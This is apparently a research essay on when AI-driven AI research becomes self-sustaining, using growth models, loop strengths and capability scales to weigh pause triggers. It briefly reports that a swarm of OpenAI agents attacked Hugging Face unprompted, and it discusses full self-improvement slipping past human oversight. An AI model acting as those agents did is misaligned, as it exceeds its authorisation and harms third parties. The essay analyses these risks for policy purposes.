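# Locating the capability level at which AI research feedback becomes self-sustaining

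## The proposal to act at the point where AI research sustains itself

Anyone who wants to pause AI development before humans lose control of it has to decide when the pause should begin. One option is a level trigger, a rule that requires an action, such as a pause, once AI systems reach a stated level of capability. A natural candidate for that level is the point at which AI systems improve AI research so much that progress speeds up without additional people, chips or money.

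AI companies already use AI systems to build better AI systems, which then help with the next round. This kind of feedback is common in technology. Better computer chips, for example, run the tools that engineers use to design the next chips. The effect depends on how strong the feedback is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a discovery adds 10 units of progress, that the improved AI system then finds enough to add 8 more, and that the round after adds 6.4. The rounds keep shrinking, so the burst of progress dies out and the total never passes 50. If the second round adds 12 units instead of 8, the third adds 14.4 and the fourth more than 17, and progress accelerates without further investment until something else stops it. The dividing line is the point at which each round adds as much as the one before.

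Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the dividing line an exact form. They speak of self-sustaining acceleration when AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or chips. The test is how much a 1% gain in the efficiency of AI software raises the rate of new discoveries, counting every path by which the gain feeds back into research. If the answer is less than 1%, the growth rate falls as the software improves and progress fizzles out. At exactly 1%, growth stays exponential at a steady rate, and above 1% each gain raises the growth rate further. That percentage is the loop strength, and the capability level at which it first exceeds one, if there is such a level, is the crossing level. (A related quantity, the returns to research, decides the matter once AI systems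 do all the research; its critical value is also one.)

People often confuse this point with full automation, when AI systems can do every AI research task at least as well and as cheaply as people. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find fast enough, or if some scarce input limits the feedback loop. The popular term "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion, because some writers apply it to any feedback and others only to full autonomy. Two of the paper's authors explain in a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that they stopped using the term in a technical sense for this reason.

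The threshold attracts attention as a place to pause because companies and governments can slow progress below it by holding staff and chips constant, while above it progress keeps accelerating despite the same freeze. A pause that starts much earlier gives up the benefits of AI while progress can still be controlled this way, and one that starts later has to stop progress that is already accelerating. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes how, in the second case, capabilities useful for weapons or cyberattacks might improve so quickly that governments fail to recognise the threat in time to act.

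Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives another reason for pausing late, though not for choosing this particular point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) questions how useful the pause that people called for in 2023 would have been. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people very effectively, so safety researchers would have had little to study. He thinks an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

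The same essay contains a reason not to rely on the crossing alone. Amodei's other main worry is an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The attack didn't require a self-sustaining loop, so a trigger at the crossing would deal with runaway progress, but other rules would be needed for dangers like this one.

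### What AI research consists of

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) divides the work of building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the computing infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and pick the next idea to try. Famous breakthroughs arrive years apart, and most progress between them is incremental. A team scales something up, sees what breaks, fixes it and tries again.

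Automation means that AI systems take over parts of this work, and the automated share is the fraction they can do. This share can exceed the fraction they actually do because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, slow adoption or regulation may keep people in research jobs that AI systems could fill.

Most of the debate concerns software, which covers algorithms, data, code and the research process itself. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, this is because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. A large acceleration from better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, would be a software-driven intelligence explosion.

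AI research uses computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute is used to produce the final model. Experimental compute is used to test ideas, often by training smaller models that customers never see. Inference compute is used to run trained models, including any that do research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. They found no public data on how much inference compute companies devote to research.

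That last quantity matters because it limits how many AI researchers a company could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI systems would cost no more to run than today's systems. It also doesn't consider whether that many researchers would have enough compute for experiments to test their ideas.

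Software progress is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency doubles. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700. A company can use such a gain to make a cheaper model or to train a better one on the same chips. The better model can then do more of the research that raises algorithmic efficiency.

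### Two scales for stating a level

A level trigger needs a scale, and two are in common use. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's flagship model a score of 167. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a score of 125.8. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

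METR's time horizon is easier to picture. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Anthropic's summary of the results gives about four minutes for its model Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR found "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its current tasks can measure. The time horizon of the most capable models therefore has a lower bound but no exact current value, which would make it awkward to use in a rule.

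Cunningham and colleagues concede that both measures have flaws. A deeper problem is that neither captures how much a better model speeds up development of the next one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes the same criticism of tests that give AI systems actual research tasks, saying that they measure components of the feedback loop but not its causal strength.

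### How much research AI systems already do

The companies report that in 2026 AI systems do most of their coding and a smaller but fast-growing part of the rest of the work. Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI or Anthropic, cite a broader Anthropic figure, the proportion of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges in the September post reporting these ratings that its own models made them. OpenAI describes AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company", and Google describes it in almost all work that involves writing code. The resulting speedup in research is much less certain. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic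 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI model, but Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. It also reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

### Who has called for a pause, and at what point

In the summer of 2026, demands to slow self-improving AI became common among the people who build it. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) described the language as "notably careful and slightly vague", and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted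 that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Fist and Khan, two policy researchers at the Institute for Progress, quote his remark and ask what "pacing" means. The question is fair because the signatories did not commit to a particular speed or level.

Anthropic had gone a little further in June. It wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that it expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but it did not specify any of these.

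Amodei's September essay is more urgent. He writes that AI progress has become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, and that "we must slow the pace". He wants governments and companies to limit the rate of unchecked progress, but says explicitly that he does not mean a halt to training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei uses "full" to mean that models build their successors, which build theirs, with no human intervention or understanding. In a passage reproduced in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei looks for "a principled way to draw a line" between that extreme and today's mundane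 uses. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Unlike a level trigger, a waiting period applies to each significantly better model, whatever its capability level, and lengthens every turn of the loop. In Burtsev's model, a longer delay slows the amplification but does not move the dividing line, so a loop that was self-sustaining before the rule would remain so. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the 60-to-90-day version would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and the 14-day version by about two weeks. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and he generously assumes that the longer period would apply to every incremental improvement from January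 2027.

Lifland and the mathematician Olle Häggström want something stronger, a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time for an international agreement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop the car instead of easing off the accelerator. Because both want to pause now, they don't need a capability level to decide when to act. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* bases a rule on a ceiling on risk as judged by outside assessors, for example less than 1% existential risk per month for the companies.

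Chan and colleagues come closer to proposing action based on capability levels. They suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and strengthening reporting and auditing requirements for companies whose AI systems exceed some threshold of research ability. They leave that threshold for policymakers to set, and admit that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is "tricky" and needs future work.

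The clearest example of a level trigger is an older scheme that concerns other capabilities. In *Coordinated Pausing*, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause certain activities when a model fails, and resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty. Several AI companies have similar thresholds in their own safety policies. The pause depends on what a model can do to the world, regardless of how strong the research feedback loop is.

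Nobody appears to have proposed a pause that begins exactly where AI research becomes self-sustaining. Amodei's speed limit is perhaps the closest, but the danger he has in mind is people being absent from the process, which could happen before or after loop strength passes one.

Anyone writing such a rule would need to know whether AI research becomes self-sustaining at a particular level of capability and, if so, where that level lies. Burtsev argues that the transition depends on the structure of the research loop and need not occur at any particular level. Two companies with equally capable models could then differ in whether their research sustains itself, because one is more effective at turning AI-generated research into better models. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger. If a crossing level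 exists, that would put it somewhere above today's systems, though nobody has directly measured how far above.

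## The returns parameter and its critical value of one

The idea that machines could improve themselves until progress explodes comes from I. J. Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that an explosion would "clearly" occur once a machine was good enough to design an even better one. By 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, "clearly" had become "unquestionably". The argument takes up a single paragraph. Spelled out, roughly as the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) does in *The Singularity*, it has four steps:

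1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. If people designed it, that includes a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine could do the same, and so could every machine after it, so intelligence would explode.

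The explosion in the fourth step doesn't follow from the rest, because each machine could be better than its designer by any amount, however small. Chalmers calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how it could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but even an infinite series of them never gets more than about 21% above the starting point.

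Good also left out how long each machine would take to design. If each took ten times as long as the one before, the machines would keep getting better, but too slowly to count as an explosion. For AI research, we can fill both gaps by assuming that improvements do not get harder to find faster than the researchers get better at finding them.

Whether that premise is true seems to depend on how one measures "better". Chalmers concedes that almost any intelligence scale on which Good's argument works can be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, so that the argument fails. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the proportionality thesis using evidence from hardware. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his critique, the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but exponential hardware gains brought only linear gains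 at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to hardware. It is weaker evidence against self-sustaining research, which doesn't require the AI researchers to become more intelligent. If better software lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips, its research effort doubles. Whether the research sustains itself then depends on how much progress the extra effort brings.

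### The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treats AI research feedback as an investment problem. An AI system can work on better algorithms or on getting more and faster computers, both of which increase how much work it can do next. Yudkowsky calls the payoff the "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

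He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it emits neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. On 2 December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out of the pile in steps. While k was below one, the neutron level rose after each step and then levelled off. Before the last step Fermi predicted that "the trace will climb and continue to climb". The neutron level then doubled every two minutes until he shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

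At that point k was only 1.0006. The growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged with a delay, and without them k would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. Had k been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a self-sustaining reaction therefore depends heavily on how long each round takes. In AI research, the delays include the time needed to run experiments and train new models.

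Fermi could stop so close to the critical point because he understood uranium well enough to calculate beforehand that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody understands AI algorithms well enough to make such a forecast, and he hopes only to answer coarser questions, such as whether self-improving AI can go critical at all. This is a problem for any plan to start a pause at exactly the critical point.

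Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested. If 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 6.9 units (the natural logarithm of 1,000), reinvesting that gain raises the total gain by about 0.1%, and further rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", AI systems improve the way the world economy has grown, roughly exponentially over decades through reinvested gains. In an "intelligence explosion", growth is much faster because AI systems can improve their own algorithms and hardware, whereas people have never been able to redesign their brains.

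He says he isn't using the reactor as an argument by analogy, and the comparison breaks down in places. Uranium bricks don't push the control rod back out, whereas a company or an AI system that meets an obstacle will look for a way around it. Growth also follows a different pattern. When k is above one, a reactor's chain reaction grows exponentially, at a steady percentage rate. In the standard model of research, growth is exponential exactly at the critical value, and above it the growth rate itself keeps rising.

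### The law of idea production

That model comes from economics, where it describes human researchers. In the economist Paul Romer's 1990 theory of growth, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so twice as many researchers means twice the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of industrialised countries contradicts this prediction, and proposed a modified theory. Applied to AI, with A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, Jones's law is:

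rate of improvement in A = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace and plays no part in the threshold.

The exponent λ describes duplication of effort. If λ is 1, doubling the research effort doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the rate by only 41%, because people working at the same time repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Economists call this "stepping on toes". *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

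The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0 they don't get harder, and a constant research effort produces the same percentage growth every year. At β = 1 the same effort adds a constant absolute amount each year, so percentage growth falls as the total rises. Above 1, even the absolute gains shrink. If β is negative, each discovery makes further growth easier.

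Romer's theory is the special case of Jones's law with λ = 1 and β = 0. If it were true of AI research, Good would have been right, because more AI researchers would raise the growth rate, faster growth would bring more AI researchers, and nothing in the equation would slow this feedback. Jones's law also allows for ideas getting harder to find. When β is positive, the outcome depends on parameter values that have to be measured.

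The most important parameter is r, the returns to research, which equals λ/β. Erdil and colleagues explain that when effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If research effort grows by 10% a year, efficiency grows by about 8% a year at r = 0.8 and by about 12% at r = 1.2. r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles, though if λ is below one, this holds only while effort grows at a steady rate. Researchers can therefore try to estimate r from the work of human scientists, before AI systems can do all the research.

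Erdil and colleagues also give a rule for choosing the scale. The law suits a measure of efficiency only if exponential growth in effort eventually produces exponential growth in that measure. This rule limits the freedom to rescale that Chalmers worried about but doesn't remove it, because the data often fit several measures about equally well.

### Why progress accelerates when r exceeds one

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the idea with a toy model. A fixed set of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, progress slows. The first doubling takes two months, the second takes two researchers three months to write six papers, and the third takes four researchers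 four and a half months to write 18 papers.

Now suppose that each doubling requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. Two researchers finish the next three papers in a month and a half, and four researchers finish the 4.5 papers after that in about five weeks. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but doubling the workforce more than makes up for this if the papers needed for each doubling rise by less than a factor of two. In the slowing case r is about 0.63, and in the accelerating case it is about 1.71.

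Jones's law gives the same result for any values of λ and β. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* assumes that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, c. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. When efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research. Research effort is therefore compute times efficiency, or R = c × A.
2. Put this into the law. The rate of improvement becomes θ × (c × A)^λ × A^(1−β), which simplifies to θ × c^λ × A^(1+λ−β).
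3. Divide by A to get the percentage growth rate, θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β).
4. Since θ and c are constant, the growth rate can change only through A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, this term grows as A grows, so progress accelerates. If λ equals β, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls.

For positive β, λ is greater than β exactly when r = λ/β is greater than one.

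The exponent in the second step, 1 + λ − β, is the loop strength from the previous section. With a fixed human staff and no help from AI systems, it would be 1 − β, which is below one whenever ideas get harder to find. Full automation adds λ because every gain in efficiency also enlarges the research workforce.

In this model, a company with more chips makes faster progress than a rival with fewer, but both have the same critical value because the condition doesn't include the amount of compute. A larger fixed stock of chips cannot turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. A stock that keeps growing can, which is why Epoch AI calls the fixed-compute assumption conservative. Epoch AI also warns that the model includes only the researchers' thinking as an input, so it overstates the case for acceleration if progress also depends on experiments that need nearly as much compute even with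 better software.

The same equation shows how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. Each doubling of efficiency requires twice the absolute gain of the last, while efficiency grows 2^(1+λ−β) times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With no duplication of effort (λ = 1), this factor is 2^(1/r−1). The table gives the results for four values of r, and shows how long ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) would take if the first took one month.

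| r | β | Loop strength | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 1.89 | 0.53 | 1.47 | 0.72 | 3.5 months |

Progress continues when r is below one, though many writers call this case a fizzle. At r = 0.8 and λ = 1, efficiency eventually grows with the fourth power of time, which is slower than any exponential but still a great deal of growth.

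Growth is exactly steady only at r = 1, which looks like an improbable coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest that human reactions could still keep progress nearly steady. People might put up barriers when progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed lockdowns during the Covid pandemic.

Duplication of effort reduces the acceleration but does not change the critical value. With λ = 0.5 and r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, compared with 0.89 without duplication, and ten doublings take almost eight months.

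### Fast progress without self-sustaining acceleration

A large one-off speed-up can look like self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose AI systems take over all research at once and total research effort rises tenfold. With λ = 1, progress immediately becomes ten times as fast, whatever r is. If r = 0.8, progress then slows, but it returns to its old rate only after efficiency has risen 10,000-fold. If efficiency had been doubling every six months before the change, that rise would take more than two and a half years.

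Eth and Davidson make the same point with r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They liken this very roughly to the yearly progress of the best AI systems when they wrote, including gains from better and more numerous chips, but by then the systems would be able to do all AI research. They advise anyone planning a pause around that time to account for this possibility. A rule that applies only once r exceeds one would never take effect in this case, however dangerous the systems became.

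At r = 1.01 progress is self-sustaining, but the tenth doubling takes only about 6% less time than the first. Nobody could reliably detect such a small change in real data, so the speed of progress would be a poor guide to whether AI research had just become self-sustaining.

### Why full automation isn't the same condition

Full automation justifies only the first step of the derivation, in which research effort equals compute times efficiency. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on λ and β. If r is below one, progress on a fixed stock of chips will slow down even if AI systems can do every research task better than people.

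Full automation is not always necessary either. Chalmers points out that the recursive process could in principle begin with a system far below human intelligence if it were good enough at designing its successor, though he adds that such systems may not exist. A more ordinary possibility is that AI systems do most of the research and people do the rest. If r is well above one, the feedback might then become self-sustaining at a capability level below full automation.

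### Acceleration and infinite capability

Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion strictly, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Eth and Davidson use the term more loosely, for a period of very rapid and accelerating progress that results in significantly superhuman AI. Self-sustaining acceleration requires less than either definition, because the growth rate only has to rise as the software improves.

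If r stays above one forever, the equation does lead to infinity. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of one month, the whole series of infinitely many doublings, including the first, fits into 9.2 months at r = 1.2 and into 3.6 months at r = 1.89. Chalmers quotes an early version of this reasoning from Yudkowsky, who in 1996 imagined computing speed doubling after two years, then after one year, then after six months, so that the whole series would end within four years. (Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the estimate.)

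Software cannot improve forever on fixed chips. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches physical limits and to reach zero at those limits, where further research brings no progress. They see no good reason to think these limits lie only slightly above the first systems able to automate AI research. Human brains are probably not the best possible design, and training such systems will most likely take far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood. Acceleration could therefore continue a very long way before stopping, but how far is highly uncertain.

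The acceleration could also stop early. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a growth spurt and expect AI systems to cause some, because AI will probably help more with some parts of AI development than with others. For example, suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no compute, the other would still use half the original amount, so overall efficiency could at most double. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

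In such cases the loop strength may be above one while the easy gains last, then fall below it. A regulator who measures a value above one can infer that progress is accelerating now, but not how long the acceleration will continue.

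## From the returns parameter to a level of capability

A rule requiring companies to pause when r exceeds one would not work as a capability-level trigger. r reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much researchers duplicate each other's work. In most models neither depends on how good the AI systems are, so r does not rise when a company builds a better one. If r is 1.2 for AI software today, it was probably about 1.2 ten years ago, when people did all the research, and the rule would have required a pause then. Eth and Davidson even expect r to fall as software approaches its physical limits, whereas a trigger needs a measure that rises with capability.

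The critical value of one comes from models that assume full automation. For example, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models progress after AI systems have taken over all the research, though it mentions an earlier model by Davidson that covered partial automation.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that such models track the efficiency of AI systems but not their intelligence, so he prefers to call the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He treats this result as a lower bound, since the AI systems doing the research could also work on making their successors more intelligent. The omission is serious for a level trigger, because such models don't distinguish an AI system that can fix a bug from one that can run a research programme.

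The returns parameter r describes what would happen if AI systems did all the research. To find a crossing level, we also need to know how strongly research responds to better AI before full automation. This response rises with capability. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### How feedback loops add up

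Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it helps produce. An arrow's strength is an elasticity, the percentage change in the second quantity caused by a 1% change in the first. A feedback loop is a path of arrows from algorithmic efficiency back to the rate at which researchers improve it.

We find the strength of one loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI systems 2% more capable on some scale, and that each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.3%. The strength of that loop is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If there are several loops, we add their strengths to get the overall loop strength. Progress accelerates by itself when this sum exceeds one.

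The basic version of the model has two loops. In the first, efficiency directly affects the rate of discovery, because past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. The strength of this loop in Jones's law is 1 − β. In the second, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, efficiency affects AI capability, which then affects the rate of discovery.

If β is 0.8, the direct loop has a strength of 0.2. Adding the core loop's 0.6 gives a total of 0.8, so progress slows down unless the company adds people or chips. If later models are more useful for research, so that each 1% increase in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.45% instead of 0.3%, the core loop rises to 0.9 and the total to 1.1, and progress accelerates. Ideas are no easier to find than before, and with no duplication of effort, r is 1.25 in both cases. The crossing level is the capability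 level at which the response of discovery to capability passes its critical value of 0.4.

The condition depends on only one kind of capability, the ability to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this narrow capability and distinguish it from the broad capabilities that produce economic value. Algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate while progress on most economically useful tasks stayed slow, which they think is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. A trigger based on a general capability score could miss this acceleration, because the score might rise slowly while the ability to improve algorithms rose fast.

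### The three-term condition

To connect the condition to data, Cunningham and colleagues assume that human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute combine into a single quantity, research effort, and that AI affects the rate of discovery only by adding to this effort. Acceleration then requires that:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

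The first term is r. We can derive the condition from the loop strength in three steps:

1. The direct loop contributes 1 − β. The core loop contributes λ times the two responses, where λ is the exponent on research effort in Jones's law.
2. The total exceeds one when λ times the two responses is greater than β.
3. Dividing both sides by β turns λ/β into r and gives the condition above.

In the invented example, the product is 1.25 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.75 for the earlier models and 1.25 × 0.45 × 2 = 1.125 for the later ones. These values differ from the loop strengths of 0.8 and 1.1, but both measures rise above 1 at the same moment. Under full automation, AI systems do all the research, so a 1% gain in efficiency provides 1% more research effort. The second and third terms then multiply to 1, so the condition depends only on r.

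When growth is steady, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Effort is hard to measure because it combines inputs as different as people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues propose averaging the growth rates of all the inputs, weighted by how much a company spends on each. If a company spends half its research budget on staff, whose number grows by 20% a year, and half on experimental compute, which grows by 40%, its research effort grows by about 30% a year.

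Spending shares are suitable weights if the company gets as much research as it can for its money, because it will then spend most on the inputs that contribute most. If it misjudges which inputs those are, the shares still reflect its beliefs about them. Another option is to subtract inflation from the growth in total research spending, but no existing price index suits AI research, where compute prices fall quickly and wages do not. A harder problem is that the whole method relies on steady growth, so it would become unreliable once AI systems began to speed up research, which is when a regulator would most want to use it.

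The response of research effort to capability is the hardest term to measure, and two of the paper's authors say in their note for METR that the effect of capability on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain relationship in the model. The most direct approach would be a randomised trial in which some researchers get a more capable model than others. In surveys, staff at AI companies estimate a different quantity, which is how much more they produce with AI than without it. A researcher who is four times as productive with AI might owe most of that gain to the first good coding assistant and get very little from the next model.

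The second approach also uses spending. Cunningham and colleagues multiply inference compute's share of research spending by the percentage increase in copies of a model that would be equivalent to a 1% gain in its capability. If inference takes 40% of the budget and a 1% gain in capability is equivalent to 0.5% more copies, that gain raises research effort by 0.2%. Companies don't publish inference's share of their research spending. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), studies the same relationship, which he calls "marginal returns to intelligence", and proposes linking AI benchmarks to the opportunities for faster progress in each field of research.

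Cunningham and colleagues consider the response of capability to efficiency the best-measured term. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect on a model as doubling its training compute, so they can estimate the term from existing data on how much benchmark scores rise with training compute. The assumption may be wrong, since they also cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest models than for small ones. Accelerating efficiency leads to accelerating capability only if this third term does not shrink as efficiency improves. They think it is roughly constant, because capability scores have risen by a similar amount with each doubling of compute over a very wide range.

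The values of the second and third terms depend on the capability scale, but their product does not. Switching to a scale on which every 1% gain counts as 2% would double the third term and halve the second. The choice between the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon therefore affects how to state a crossing level, but not whether research has become self-sustaining.

### How much of the research effort AI systems have to supply

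A simple case shows how r and capability together determine the crossing. The calculation is an illustration and not a published result. Suppose people and AI systems combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results:

research effort = (human input)^(1−f) × (AI input)^f

The exponent f is the share of research effort that AI systems supply. Human input is fixed, and AI input is a fixed stock of compute times algorithmic efficiency. The crossing then follows in three steps:

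1. When efficiency doubles, AI input doubles and research effort rises by a factor of 2^f. If f is 0.5, effort rises by 41%.
2. In percentage terms, a 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by f%. The second and third terms of the condition therefore multiply to f.
3. The condition becomes f × r > 1, so the crossing comes at f = 1/r.

If the returns parameter r is 1.2, AI systems would have to supply 83% of research effort before progress accelerated by itself. The required share falls to 53% at r = 1.89 and 28% at r = 3.6. At r = 1, even full automation gives only steady exponential growth, and below 1 no share is large enough for progress to accelerate by itself.

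With r = 1.2 again and no duplication of effort, each doubling of efficiency takes 26% longer than the last if AI systems supply half the research effort, but about 5% less time if they supply 90%. Only the second case would meet a rule based on self-sustaining acceleration, even though r is the same in both. Setting a capability level as the trigger would therefore require knowing both r and how f, the AI share of research effort, rises with a model's measured capability.

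The quantity f is the percentage by which research effort would grow if AI input grew by 1%. By the spending argument above, a company that used its budget well would spend a fraction f of it on AI researchers. A company whose AI systems write nearly all its code would still have a low f if it spent most of its money on staff and experiments. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of merged code therefore isn't comparable to the 83% for f, although the numbers are close.

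The illustration also keeps f fixed as efficiency improves, but a better model may take over tasks that only people could do before. If AI labour is already plentiful, this extends its benefits to more of the research, so the feedback is stronger than it would be with f fixed. Acceleration could then begin at a share below 1/r, at least while automation kept spreading.

### Why the required share rises when tasks depend on each other

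The Cobb–Douglas function assumes that people and AI systems can replace each other fairly easily. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is one for Cobb–Douglas. A 1% increase in AI labour raises research effort by f% however plentiful AI labour already is, so enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of people.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks such substitution is implausible for AI research. He criticises the standard model, which allows even easier substitution, using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better research than Radford. If they wouldn't, then many copies of a weak AI system can't substitute for one that can do the hardest tasks.

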